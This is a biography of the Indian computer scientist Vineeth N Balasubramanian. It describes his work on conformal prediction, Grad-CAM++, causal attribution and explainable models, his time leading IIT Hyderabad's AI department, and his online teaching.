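# Vineeth N Balasubramanian: a professional biography

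## Education and research at Arizona State University, to 2013

Vineeth N Balasubramanian is an Indian computer scientist who works on machine learning, computer vision and explaining neural networks' decisions. Since October 2024 he has been a Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research India in Bangalore, on long leave from a professorship at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Hyderabad. Some sources list him as Vineeth N B or N. B. Vineeth. His *Curriculum Vitae* is the fullest record of his career and the only source for some of the early dates.

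Much of his work concerns classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to assign a new case, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of categories. A deep neural network, which can be used as a classifier, is a model made of many layers of simple units that learns the strengths of the connections between them from data. The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) are public engineering universities, and the one in Hyderabad is among the newer ones.

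### From mathematics to Arizona

Balasubramanian earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics (1999), a master's in mathematics (2001) and a Master of Technology in computer science (2003) at Sri Sathya Sai Institute of Higher Learning in India. He received gold medals for the bachelor's degree and the Master of Technology. From October 2003 to July 2005 he was an applications engineer at the software company Oracle in Hyderabad. His first listed conference paper, on joining frames of compressed video into a single picture, dates from August 2004. In 2005 he moved to Arizona State University in Tempe, where he worked as a research and teaching associate while studying for his doctorate.

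In a 2021 interview with Analytics India Magazine, *In Conversation With Vineeth N Balasubramanian, Head Of AI, IIT Hyderabad*, he said that his interest in machine learning developed gradually, not from any one event. His interest in mathematics came first. His master's thesis in image processing was "perhaps" his first step into the field, and his doctoral work in an interdisciplinary group then introduced him to applied research. Machine learning suited him as a middle ground between mathematics and applied work. His degrees and early papers fit this retrospective account reasonably well.

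The interdisciplinary group was the Center for Cognitive Ubiquitous Computing (CUbiC), which builds technology for people with disabilities and for healthcare. Its staff included computer scientists, psychologists, designers and health professionals. CUbiC's premise was that designers had drawn most of their ideas from the "able" population, and that starting from the needs of disabled people would lead to better technology for everybody. Its projects included a reader, a note taker and an "interaction assistant" for social situations.

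Balasubramanian's adviser was CUbiC's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, a professor of computer science who later headed the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Panchanathan told PBS, in *Augmenting Social Cues for the Disabled*, that assistive technology for blind people had mostly dealt with navigation and reading. In December 2009, Balasubramanian, Chakraborty and colleagues had similarly written in *Human-Centered Machine Learning in a Social Interaction Assistant* that most devices helped blind users deal with objects and surroundings, such as a computer monitor or road traffic. CUbiC's responses included a belt of vibration motors that signals a conversation partner's distance and direction, according to IGERT's *Faculty awarded NSF I-Corps grant*. Balasubramanian was the third of five authors on a 2008 paper about the belt, which won a best-paper award at a workshop on touch and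 sound interfaces.

### Conformal prediction

His 2010 dissertation, *Conformal Predictions in Multimedia Pattern Recognition*, addressed the more general problem of attaching a reliable measure of confidence to a learning program's answer. In its summary, Balasubramanian argued that people can hedge a decision when they are unsure, but that machine learning could not yet do so dependably. Existing methods either required strong assumptions about the data or gave results too unreliable to use.

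Balasubramanian's thesis extended conformal prediction, a method that outputs sets of possible answers and keeps their long-run error rate within a limit chosen in advance. Vladimir Vovk of Royal Holloway, University of London, who had developed the method with Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, sat on the dissertation committee with Jieping Ye and Baoxin Li.

*A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) describes the procedure. It starts with a nonconformity measure, a formula that scores how different a case is from the others. To test a possible label for a new case, the method provisionally gives the case that label and scores every case, old and new. The label's p-value is the share of all scores that are at least as large as the new case's. A low p-value means the new case would be unusual under that label. The method keeps every label whose p-value exceeds the error limit.

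In an invented example, a clinic has records of 19 past patients, each marked "complication" or "no complication", and its doctors accept an error limit of 10%. Under the assumption that a new patient will have a complication, six of the 20 scores, including her own, are at least as large as hers. The p-value is 6/20 = 0.30, which is above the limit, so "complication" stays in the set. If she is instead assumed to have no complication, her score is larger than all the others. The p-value is then 1/20 = 0.05, which is below the limit, so "no complication" drops out and the set contains only "complication".

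The 10% limit comes from counting ranks. It assumes the patients are exchangeable, meaning every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's score under her true label is then equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks. The method discards the true label only if that score is among the two largest, and the chance of that is at most 2 in 20. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the scores. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that even random scores would give sets with the promised error rate, though the sets would be useless.

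The prediction for the same invented patient changes with the limit. Below 5%, the set includes both labels, because with 19 past cases no p-value can be smaller than 1/20. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states more generally that when the sample is too small for the confidence demanded, the method returns every possible answer. At a limit of 30%, the set is empty, so it must be wrong. Shafer and Vovk accept such cases as consistent with the guarantee, since they count towards the permitted errors. But anyone who sees an empty set knows that this prediction is wrong, so the stated confidence can no longer serve as betting odds on it.

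The guarantee therefore holds on average, over both the past data and the new case, and not for each patient. A method could meet a 10% limit overall while erring far more often on patients who are hard to classify and hardly at all on the easy ones. According to *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), no method can meet the limit for every kind of patient separately without producing degenerate prediction sets.

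### The dissertation's three contributions

A good conformal predictor is both valid and efficient. Validity means that errors stay within the chosen limit, which the theory guarantees whenever the data are exchangeable. Efficiency means that the prediction sets are small. A set containing both "complication" and "no complication" is always correct but of no use to a doctor. The theory does not guarantee efficiency, which depends on the classifier and the nonconformity measure. The first and most developed part of Balasubramanian's thesis addresses this problem.

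The approach was to learn a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. *Multiple Kernel Learning for Efficient Conformal Predictions*, a December 2010 workshop paper by Balasubramanian, Chakraborty and Panchanathan, developed this approach for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by looking at the cases most like it. Their nonconformity score is the sum of the distances from a case to its k nearest neighbours with the same label, divided by the sum of the distances to its k nearest neighbours with other labels. For the prediction sets to be small, this ratio must be low under the right label and high under the wrong one, so a good kernel should push the two classes apart and pull the members of each class together.

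The paper combines those aims by minimising ½wᵀ(I + λS)w, while requiring every training case to fall on the correct side of the boundary by some margin. The vector w sets the direction of the boundary, and I is the identity matrix. S measures how widely the cases scatter within their own classes, and λ sets how much that scatter counts. A small wᵀSw keeps each class compact, and a small wᵀw gives a wide gap between the classes, as in a support vector machine, a standard classifier that maximises this gap. A change of coordinates turns the problem into an ordinary support vector machine problem, and the program can then learn how much weight to give each of several ready-made kernels.

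The data came from a cardiology practice in Phoenix, Advanced Cardiac Specialists. They covered 2,312 patients who had received a drug-eluting stent (a small tube that holds a coronary artery open and releases medicine) between 2003 and 2007. The task was to predict whether a patient would suffer complications within a year, such as a clot or renewed narrowing of the artery. The researchers shuffled the records, trained on 75% of them, tested on the remaining 578 patients, and repeated the experiment five times. They then counted how often each method returned both labels.

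| Method | Both labels at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, k = 3 | 1 | 181 | 522 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 15 | 0 | 193 | 500 |
| Single polynomial kernel | 2 | 176 | 517 |
| Learned mixture, polynomial kernels | 0 | 141 | 461 |
| Learned mixture, Gaussian kernels | 0 | 137 | 470 |

At 95% confidence, the learned kernels cut the uninformative answers from 181 to 137, or from about 31% of test patients to 24%, which is a useful gain. At 90% there was almost nothing left to improve, and at 99% even the better methods left about four patients in five with both labels. The paper gives one "best representative" count for each classifier and no spread across the five repeats, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap might disappear with another shuffle.

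In an earlier study of the same patients, *Support Vector Machine Based Conformal Predictors for Risk of Complications* (2009), Balasubramanian, Ramkiran and colleagues examined validity. They reported that their classifier was right for 94% of test patients, and that errors stayed within 5% at the 95% confidence level and within 10% at the 90% level. The work made Balasubramanian a finalist for a young investigator award at that year's Computers in Cardiology conference.

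The 2009 abstract's claim of "valid" confidence for individual patients is slightly overstated. Each patient gets their own set, but the 5% limit applies to the procedure's error rate across patients. This matters more than usual because the stent data are described as "imbalanced" in a companion paper in his publication list, meaning that one outcome was much rarer than the other. An overall error rate of 5% could then hide a high rate among patients with the rarer outcome. The shuffling made the training and test patients exchangeable by design, but it could not do the same for later patients at another hospital or with a newer stent.

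The second contribution concerned how to combine p-values when several classifiers, or several kinds of data, each produce one for the same label. Taking the smallest would break the guarantee, because with two p-values and a 10% limit, the chance that at least one wrongly rules out the true label can reach 20%. Balasubramanian compared statistical rules for merging p-values and found that quantile combination methods, which convert each p-value to a point on a standard probability distribution and then add the results, kept the confidence values calibrated.

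The third contribution was a method of active learning, in which a program selects the new examples worth having a person label. Labelling is often the expensive part of building a medical or visual data set. His method worked online, taking examples as they arrived and using their conformal p-values to decide which to send for labelling and add to the classifier's training. It could also draw on several sources of data at once, which connects it to the second contribution.

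He tried these ideas on four problems in healthcare and assistive technology, chosen because mistakes in those fields can have serious consequences. Two involved predicting a category. One of these was the risk of complications after a stent, and the other was the identity of a person from more than one kind of data. The remaining two involved predicting a number, so the prediction set was an interval. One was estimating the direction in which a head is turned, which is needed in a device that describes a conversation to a blind person. The other was predicting which parts of a medical image stand out to a viewer.

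Balasubramanian's CV lists a nomination for Arizona State's outstanding thesis award in computer science. The publisher's biography for Balasubramanian, Ho and Vovk's *Conformal Prediction for Reliable Machine Learning* (2014) mentions a second nomination, for the annual doctoral dissertation award of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing. Neither source mentions a win.

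### Research professor, 2011 to 2013

After four months as a postdoctoral assistant at CUbiC, Balasubramanian became an Assistant Research Professor at Arizona State in January 2011. In August 2011 he gave a tutorial on conformal prediction at the main American conference on artificial intelligence, and in 2012 he developed a new course on assistive technologies. He and colleagues also wrote PyCP, an open-source conformal prediction toolkit released in 2013.

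Two NSF grants, both with Panchanathan as principal investigator, supported the disability research. The larger, about $3 million, paid for a doctoral training programme that Arizona State ran with California State University, Long Beach. Arizona State University's *Helping people with disabilities is focus of education effort* (2011) and Balasubramanian's CV both list him as the programme's research director. The programme was to offer fellowships to up to 30 doctoral students in fields from bioengineering to public policy, each of whom would spend at least a semester at the partner university. Balasubramanian told the university's news service that disabled users' requirements are unique to each person, and so capture the need to fit the individual, which all devices will face as they get smaller and faster.

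The smaller grant was for a device to convey nonverbal cues to blind people in one-to-one conversation. According to the project abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, the team planned to extract cues from a speaker's head and face, deliver them by touch, and test a prototype under realistic conditions. The only source for Balasubramanian's role as co-principal investigator is his CV; the abstract names three other team members but not him. His CV puts the grant at $499,286, while the Arizona Board of Regents' *HCC* project record gives $515,284 and a later end date, August 2015.

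He left for IIT Hyderabad in July 2013, before either grant ended. The book he edited with Vovk and Shen-Shyang Ho, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, was published in April 2014. Of its 13 chapters, two cover theory, seven cover adaptations such as active learning and anomaly detection, and four cover applications, including medical diagnosis and face recognition. The second chapter discusses conditional validity, including versions of the guarantee that hold for each label separately. For data like the stent records, these would limit errors separately for patients who had complications and for those who did not.

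## Building a research group at IIT Hyderabad, 2013 to 2022

Balasubramanian joined IIT Hyderabad's Department of Computer Science and Engineering as an Assistant Professor in July 2013 and became an Associate Professor in April 2018. In those years his research moved from conformal prediction towards deep neural networks, and then towards explaining what they do.

### From conformal prediction to deep learning

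Balasubramanian shifted gradually from active learning and conformal prediction to deep networks. According to his CV, he and his Arizona colleagues published journal papers on active learning in 2014 and 2015. He also wrote a 2015 paper with a student on using conformal predictors to choose between models, and organised an Indo-British workshop on conformal prediction that December. By then he was already working on deep networks. A start-up grant of 500,000 rupees from the institute and a graphics processor donated by Nvidia supported a project, begun in August 2014, on recognising human actions in video. A paper on training deep networks for that task won an Nvidia best-paper award in 2014. By 2017 the group was presenting programs that generate short videos from captions.

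In February 2021 he described two main lines of work in the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Interview with Vineeth N. Balasubramanian, Associate Professor, IIT Hyderabad, India*. The first was explainable AI, research on showing people why a model gave a particular output, and the second was learning from few labelled examples. He argued that large technology companies have little commercial reason to build labelled data sets for fields such as agriculture or government, so those fields need methods that work without such data sets.

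### Grad-CAM++

The group's best-known contribution to explainable AI, and one of its first, is a way of drawing heat maps over images. It applies to convolutional neural networks, deep networks that scan an image for many small visual patterns. The last scanning layer outputs a stack of feature maps, coarse grids whose high values mark where a pattern occurs. The network uses these maps to compute a score for each class, such as "dog".

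An existing method, Grad-CAM, turns the feature maps into a heat map. It first calculates a gradient for every cell of every map, meaning how fast the class score would rise if the cell's value rose slightly. It then averages the gradients within each map to get the map's weight. Finally, it multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and lays the sum over the picture.

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) identified a flaw in how Grad-CAM averages gradients. In their example, three feature maps of 80 cells each respond to different parts of a picture, with active regions of 15, 4 and 2 cells. The gradient is 1 in every active cell and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM weights the maps by 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest region almost vanishes from the heat map, even though each of its cells affects the score as much as any cell in the largest. For the same reason,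 Grad-CAM's heat map for a photograph of several dogs may show only some of them.

Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

wₖ = Σ αᵢⱼ · max(0, ∂Y/∂Aᵢⱼ)

Here wₖ is the weight of feature map k, Aᵢⱼ is the value in one of its cells, Y is the class score, and αᵢⱼ sets how much that cell's gradient counts. In the illustration, setting α to 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 in the three maps gives each a weight of 1. For a real network, the researchers derived α by requiring that the weighted maps add up to the class score. If the score first passes through an exponential function, their formula reduces to α = 1/(2 + gS) wherever the gradient is not zero. Here g is the gradient of the original score at that cell, and S is the sum of all the values in the map. The calculation needs only one backward pass, so it takes about as much computation as Grad-CAM.

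The derived formula evens out the weights less fully than the illustration suggests. With gradients of 1, it gives the three maps weights in the proportions 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The correction is still large, since the smallest region gets 57% of the largest region's weight, compared with 13% under Grad-CAM.

The researchers tested the maps on 13 volunteers who knew nothing about deep learning, using 250 images from five classes. For each image, volunteers saw a Grad-CAM map and a Grad-CAM++ map without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better described the object, or "same". Each image was worth one point, divided according to the votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23, so Grad-CAM++ won about two-thirds of the votes that expressed a preference.

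Chattopadhyay and colleagues treated this as evidence that the new maps make people trust the network more. But the volunteers were judging how well a map covered the object, and a network can rely on something else, such as the background. The test also used the five classes the network recognised best, where it was most likely to deserve trust.

A second set of tests measured more directly which parts of a picture the network relied on. The researchers dimmed each picture according to its heat map, ran it through the network and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, confidence fell by an average of 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. On a smaller collection, Pascal VOC 2007, the falls were 19.53% and 28.54%. However, Grad-CAM's maps raised the network's confidence in 21.43% of the Pascal images, compared with 18.96%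 for Grad-CAM++. The average-drop measure is also biased, because a map that highlighted the whole picture would cause no drop. Grad-CAM++ produces fuller maps by design, so part of its advantage may come from hiding less of the picture.

Other researchers soon built on the method. *Smooth Grad-CAM++* (2019) averages the gradients from many slightly altered copies of an image, and produced better maps than existing methods in its tests. In his 2021 interview with the IEEE Signal Processing Society, Balasubramanian listed uses including finding defective solar cells, counting leaves and detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. These uses are good evidence that people find the maps useful, but they don't show that the maps correctly identify what a network bases its predictions on.

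### A causal approach to attribution

A heat map is one form of attribution, an estimate of how much each input contributed to an output. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) argued that how much an input contributes is a causal question and that existing methods did not answer it properly. They cited a 2017 finding that almost all attribution methods change their results when someone adds the same constant to every input.

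Their own example was the function y = a × b, with a reference point where both inputs equal 2. They applied integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight line from the reference point to the actual input. When a is 3, the method gives it a score of about 3.5 if b is 5 and about 51 if b is 100. The score for a therefore depends heavily on b.

The group's alternative was causal attribution, an estimate of how much a model's output changes when one input is set to a value by intervention. To intervene on an input xᵢ, the method fixes it at a chosen value α (unrelated to the α in Grad-CAM++) and lets all the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The average causal effect is

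ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The first term is the average output under the intervention. The baseline is the average of that quantity over all the values xᵢ could take, treated as equally likely unless there is reason to think otherwise. In the example, suppose a ranges evenly from 0 to 4 and b averages 10. Setting a to 3 gives an average output of 30. The baseline is 20, so the causal attribution is 10, whatever value b has in a particular case.

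The researchers approximated the averages from the means and covariances of the inputs, because running all the training data through the network for every possible value would be slow. They then fitted a curve showing the effect of each input across its range. The curve describes both a single decision and the network's general behaviour.

The main assumption is that inputs do not cause one another, though they may be correlated through a shared outside cause, as neighbouring pixels are. This is plausible for pixels but much less so for medical records, where a patient's weight may affect their blood pressure. The researchers dealt separately with networks that feed each output back in as the next input, where the assumption fails. The method also measures an input's effect on the network's output rather than its effect in the world. If a network has wrongly learned to treat a harmless symptom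 as a cause of disease, the method should report a large effect for that symptom.

One experiment used artificial sequences in which only the first three values determined the correct class. A small network learned to classify them with 98.94% accuracy. Integrated gradients assigned importance to all three values, while causal attribution gave the third a score of zero. The researchers then replaced each value with random noise in a million test sequences. Noise in the first value changed 1,956 predictions, noise in the second changed nine, and noise in the third changed none. The causal score was right because the network had learned to classify the sequences without using the third value.

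The same check does not show which of the other two values mattered more to the network. Causal attribution scored the second above the first (0.72 against 0.48), and noise in the second raised the average error slightly more, but noise in the first changed far more predictions.

*Contrastive ACE* (2021) adopted the 2019 method as an unbiased measure for training models that must work on unfamiliar kinds of data. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) pointed out that integrated gradients also have a clear causal meaning, because they average the effects of many tiny changes along the line. This narrows the contrast drawn in 2019, since both methods average causal effects, though over different cases. The group addressed the method's main assumption in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023), which divides an input's total effect into a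 direct part and a part that acts through other inputs. In the medical example, the 2019 method would miss any effect that weight has through blood pressure.

### Detecting unfamiliar objects

The group's second line of work, learning from few labels, included *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021), by his doctoral student K J Joseph, Salman Khan, Fahad Khan and Balasubramanian. An ordinary detector finds only the kinds of object it was trained on. The paper set a harder task, in which a detector marks unfamiliar objects as "unknown" and then learns their classes when people supply labels, without retraining from scratch or forgetting earlier classes. The team's detector, ORE, automatically labels likely objects that match no known class as unknown. It trains the network to keep examples of each class close together and apart from other classes, then separates known from unknown objects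 with an energy score, which tends to be higher for unknown ones. The team wanted ORE to identify unknowns "without explicit supervision", but *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) found that it relied on a validation set with human-labelled unknown objects and continued training on that set. Without this extra training, ORE's average precision on known classes fell from 58.45 to 53.96, and it mistook many known objects for unknown ones. Researchers have continued to work on the task, and *Open World Object Detection* (2024) surveys several of ORE's successors.

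### Should explanation be built in?

Grad-CAM++ and the 2019 causal method both produce post-hoc explanations, which are explanations of models that have already been trained. But Balasubramanian later argued for ante-hoc explanations, which come from models trained to explain themselves, in an undated interview with INDIAai, the Indian government's AI portal. He was then head of IIT Hyderabad's AI department, which he described as about two years old, so the interview probably took place around 2021.

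His main concern was accountability. Most developers, he said, add a layer of explanation to a model already in use. If something goes wrong, it is unclear whether to blame the team that built the model or the team that built the explainer, and he expected this to become "a big legal problem". He was thinking of decisions where lives are at stake. Medical scanners may use machine learning to highlight regions for a radiologist, he noted, but they do not decide that a patient is healthy and can go home.

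He made the same argument more cautiously in his November 2022 article *Toward Explainable Deep Learning*, writing that post-hoc methods "may" have separate modules for predicting and explaining, which makes it harder to assign responsibility for errors. He also called the two approaches complementary, because a data scientist improving a model and a regulator checking its fairness need different explanations.

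The legal argument is weaker than it appears, because a company could make one team responsible for both modules, which would mostly settle who is to blame. But a related technical problem would remain, as the group points out in its own papers. If a heat map for "dog" highlights the grass, either the network relied on the grass or the heat map is wrong, and the map alone cannot show which.

Post-hoc methods also have practical advantages. Grad-CAM became popular partly because it works on a finished network, whereas its predecessor, CAM, required a particular design and extra training for each class. This matters to users such as a hospital that has bought a trained model and may be unable to rebuild it. Post-hoc explanation leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. An explanation built into a model can still be false, so someone has to test it. In his 2022 article, Balasubramanian listed how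 to evaluate explanations as an open question.

The group's own ante-hoc model shows how difficult it is to get rid of the separation. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, added three parts to an ordinary image classifier. A concept encoder condenses the classifier's internal representation into a short list of numbers, each meant to stand for a recognisable feature. A second classifier predicts the label from those numbers alone, and a decoder tries to rebuild the picture from them. The whole system trains together to minimise

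L = L_C + αL_R + βL_F

L_C penalises wrong labels, L_R penalises poor reconstructions, and L_F penalises disagreement between the two classifiers. The constants α and β weight the last two terms. The decoder is needed only in training, so the finished model runs almost as fast as the original classifier. The system can use human concept labels but does not require them.

The researchers tested it on four image collections: two general ones (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), one of animals (AwA2) and one of birds (CUB-200). The results without concept labels were as follows.

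| Data set | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy from concepts alone | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.68% | 90.86% | 99.11% |
| ImageNet | 65.09% | 59.73% | 90.22% |
| AwA2 | 81.04% | 79.29% | 97.84% |
| CUB-200 | 63.05% | 61.49% | 97.52% |

These accuracies were higher than those of an earlier self-explaining network on all four collections, and the new model needed only about 60% of that network's training time and storage. But the model's answer comes from the original classifier, and the concepts feed only the second one. On ImageNet the two classifiers disagree for almost one image in ten, and in those cases the concepts explain an answer that the model did not give. Sarkar and colleagues separated the classifiers to protect accuracy. In a concept bottleneck model, one of the earlier designs they compared with theirs, the prediction is made from the concepts,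 so the two cannot disagree. With concept labels, the group's model was more accurate than the bottleneck model on both collections where they could compare them, by 85.70% to 81.61% on AwA2 and by 65.28% to 64.17% on CUB-200.

The researchers also set the most active concepts to zero and found that accuracy dropped sharply, to 34.52% on ImageNet. They took this as a sign that the concepts explain the model's decisions. However, they measured the accuracy of the second classifier, which sees only the concepts. The drop shows that this classifier depends on the concepts, but it is little evidence about the classifier that gives the model's answer. The model therefore keeps separate modules for predicting and explaining, though it has a single team and a single training process behind it, which meets part of Balasubramanian's concern about accountability.

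### Collaborators and doctoral students

Google supported a related project with a $35,000 Research Scholar Award from April 2021 to March 2022. The project was on the connection between explainability and adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand small changes made to an input to fool it.

One of the group's longest partnerships was with C V Jawahar, a computer vision researcher at IIIT Hyderabad, a separate institute in the same city. Their first joint paper, in 2016, was on estimating people's poses in video. From 2019 to 2022 they worked on a road-safety project worth 31 million rupees, with Chetan Arora as another co-investigator. The three also worked on methods for removing rain from images and for adapting object detectors to new conditions, both of which later received US patents. Balasubramanian and Jawahar developed heat maps for face-recognition networks with their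 joint doctoral student Thrupthi Ann John.

The group worked with the University of Tokyo to apply its methods to crops. Balasubramanian was a co-investigator on a joint Indian and Japanese farming project that began in December 2016 with 50 million rupees of funding. With Japanese colleagues including Seishi Ninomiya and Wei Guo, the group published a 2019 method for estimating when rice plants put out their flowering heads. A 2020 paper on finding the heads of cereal plants in images used active learning, a subject of Balasubramanian's doctoral thesis, to reduce the work of labelling.

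Two other collaborations were closer to the group's main research. Joseph worked with Salman Khan and Fahad Khan of MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, on the open-world detector and two more papers about learning new classes without forgetting old ones. Adobe made three research gifts between 2020 and 2021. Gaurav Sinha of Adobe Research was co-investigator on two of them, and in 2022 he and the group presented an interpretable method for detecting when new data no longer resemble a model's training data.

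Balasubramanian's CV, which has entries up to mid-2026, lists eight students who completed doctorates under him and ten still working on theirs. Four of the eight had finished by the end of 2022. Adepu Ravi Sankar, who started in 2014, became a machine-learning scientist at the data company Verisk and later a research scientist at Amazon. Anirban Sarkar, who co-authored Grad-CAM++, the causal method and the ante-hoc model, became a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The CV is the only source for these jobs. Arghya Pal took a postdoctoral post at Harvard and then, in June 2022, a tenure-track position at Monash University, which Balasubramanian's website also records. Joseph graduated in 2023 and joined Adobe Research. In January 2024 his thesis on continual learning was runner-up for a data science dissertation award from the Indian branch of the Association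 for Computing Machinery's data-mining group.

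## Leading IIT Hyderabad's AI department and teaching programmes, from 2019

Balasubramanian was the first head of IIT Hyderabad's Department of Artificial Intelligence, from April 2019 to April 2022. The institute had announced the department's best-known degree three months before his term began, so it was not his creation alone.

### How the department began

The institute started with a smaller course for students of other subjects. The Hans India's *IIT-H launches course in Artificial Intelligence and Humanity* (2018) described a 12-credit minor, open from the second year, on the history, philosophy and psychology of technology and on the social and legal effects of AI. Students also did team projects, which liberal arts, design and engineering staff supervised jointly. The teaching team included Balasubramanian and five members of the liberal arts department.

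On 17 January 2019 the institute announced a four-year Bachelor of Technology (BTech) in AI, starting that year. It planned to admit about 20 students through JEE Advanced, the entrance examination for the IITs. It already offered a master's degree (MTech) in AI and machine learning. Anand (2019), in *IIT Hyderabad launches B.Tech. in Artificial Intelligence*, quoted the institute's director, U B Desai, who wanted "a complete ecosystem" for AI teaching and research. Sumohana Channappayya, the dean of research and development, told The News Minute that demand for trained people far exceeded supply. He expected AI to be especially useful in India, which has large amounts of data, with uses including health care, crop management and weather prediction. The degree would cover both the technical foundations of AI and the ethics of using it, and students of other subjects, such as chemical engineering,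 could take a minor in AI.

The announcement included a mission for the new department, so some of the planning must have come before Balasubramanian's term as head. Neither of those reports mentions him. As a machine-learning researcher who taught on the earlier minor, he may well have helped, but Desai and Channappayya were the degree's public advocates.

The institute called the degree the first of its kind in India and "likely" the third in the world, after Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The News Minute and the department's current website, IIT Hyderabad's *Department of Artificial Intelligence*, both omit "likely". The original wording is safer because a worldwide ranking depends on which degrees count as full AI degrees, and the institute did not publish a list. Other IITs have since started similar programmes. IIT Madras (2024), for example,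 announced a BTech in AI and data analytics.

### Why a separate department?

Universities have usually taught AI as a branch of computer science. Balasubramanian told INDIAai that the field had outgrown this arrangement because it now drew on electrical engineering, mathematics, robotics, civil engineering, design for how people use computers, and the liberal arts for ethics. He also argued that applying AI to any domain had become "a field by itself". A dedicated department could therefore combine basic research, applications and interdisciplinary work. He said some other IITs had schools that combined AI with other subjects, and INDIAai thought his was probably the only IIT department devoted exclusively to AI.

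These are good reasons to teach AI across disciplines, but they do not by themselves require a new department. Firstpost's *IIT Hyderabad to launch India's first B-Tech course in Artificial Intelligence* reported that the degree would take algorithms from computer science, signal processing from electrical engineering and robotics from mechanical engineering. Those departments could have run it jointly. The advantages of a separate department are mostly administrative, since it can admit its own students, set its own requirements and look for its own staff. Balasubramanian's CV lists him on the department's faculty search committee from 2021.

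The AI department shared staff with the rest of the institute. Balasubramanian was an affiliate member and kept his post in computer science. In 2021 he told Analytics India Magazine that the department's staff had backgrounds in subjects including physics, design and mechanical engineering.

This overlap makes it hard to separate the department's achievements from the institute's. When INDIAai asked about current projects, Balasubramanian mentioned a national centre for 5G mobile networks, farming research with the University of Tokyo and a new test site for drones and self-driving vehicles. He also described colleagues who used Hyderabad's traffic cameras to check whether riders wore helmets, and one who worked with the state government to look for fraud in live financial data. Several of these were institute-wide efforts, so they are better evidence of the department's surroundings than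 of its own work.

In the summer of 2019, IIT Hyderabad ran a five-week, full-time course on campus with the training company TalentSprint, aimed at graduates and young professionals from outside the institute. By 2021, the department also offered a certificate programme for people who were not IIT Hyderabad students.

The first BTech students could complete their four-year degree in 2023, after Balasubramanian had stepped down. According to his home page, the medal winners from his research group at that July's graduation included a BTech student and an MTech student in AI.

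### The department now

The department, now headed by Ganesh Ghalme, offers a BTech, a two-year MTech, a three-year MTech and a PhD, according to IIT Hyderabad. The two-year MTech has a year of courses followed by a year of research with a member of staff. The three-year MTech has two years of research, with guidance from industry as well. PhD students take a year of courses before concentrating on research.

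BTech students can choose courses in computer science, electrical engineering and mathematics, which preserves some of the breadth of the original plan. They can also spend a semester on a six-month internship. Some MTech students hold positions that the department runs jointly with companies. The department and IIIT Hyderabad organised a four-day workshop on the foundations of ethical AI for June 2026.

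### His views on AI in India

In the 2021 interview with Analytics India Magazine, Balasubramanian said he thought India was doing well at using AI. National and state governments had been enthusiastic, start-ups had appeared in many fields, and people had plenty of chances to take certificate courses. But he thought the country lagged in making advances in AI itself, whether theoretical or applied.

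He valued both applying AI and developing new methods. He thought that using AI well could improve lives across the country, while new methods might matter more for India's position in the world, because leadership in the field attracts investment. He said India had the potential "in abundance" but needed the will and the right platforms to turn it into results.

One obstacle was a shortage of mentors. He thought almost every Indian institution had talented students, but that many of their teachers, though "sincere and dedicated", had not had access to the latest topics and practices. He proposed remote mentoring for able students, especially in smaller cities and towns. Indian researchers working abroad could mentor remotely or spend a few months at an Indian university or start-up. Teachers from less prominent colleges could spend a few months at a leading institution in India or overseas.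 He wanted these schemes to be simple to run and worthwhile for everyone, including the mentors.

Balasubramanian gave no figures for the gap in research or the shortage of mentors, so his account is an informed impression from running a department. His remedies are plausible for the problem he described. A student with no specialist nearby could gain a lot from a few conversations a month, and a teacher who returns from a leading laboratory can pass on what they learned to many classes. But a visiting scheme works only if colleges can spare their best teachers, and mentoring does not provide the computers or funding that large experiments need.

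Google gave him $6,000 for a project from December 2021 to November 2022 to encourage under-represented groups to take up computing research. He used the award to host summer interns. His CV also lists mentoring at international machine-learning conferences and, in 2024 and 2025, at a clinic for Indian doctoral students.

### Teaching

In September 2020, Balasubramanian began teaching *Deep Learning for Computer Vision* on NPTEL, a national programme of free online courses from India's leading technical institutes. He has offered the course every year since, and it has drawn his largest audience, with more than 50,000 total registrations according to his CV.

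That total is plausible. Balasubramanian's page for the 2021 run of *Deep Learning for Computer Vision* shows 6,427 learners, and the 2023 run had 7,730. If the seven runs from 2020 to 2026 matched the average of those two, the total would be about 49,500. These figures count registrations, so they would include anyone who enrolled twice two times, and many people probably did not finish. In 2023 only 683 people, or about 9%, registered for the examination, though others may have followed the lectures without wanting a certificate.

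Balasubramanian's *Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2023) sets out a 12-week syllabus for senior undergraduates and postgraduates who have already taken a machine learning course. The first three weeks cover older methods, such as finding edges and matching features between pictures. Students then study deep neural networks, starting with how they learn and classify images. Later weeks cover video, image captions and programs that generate pictures.

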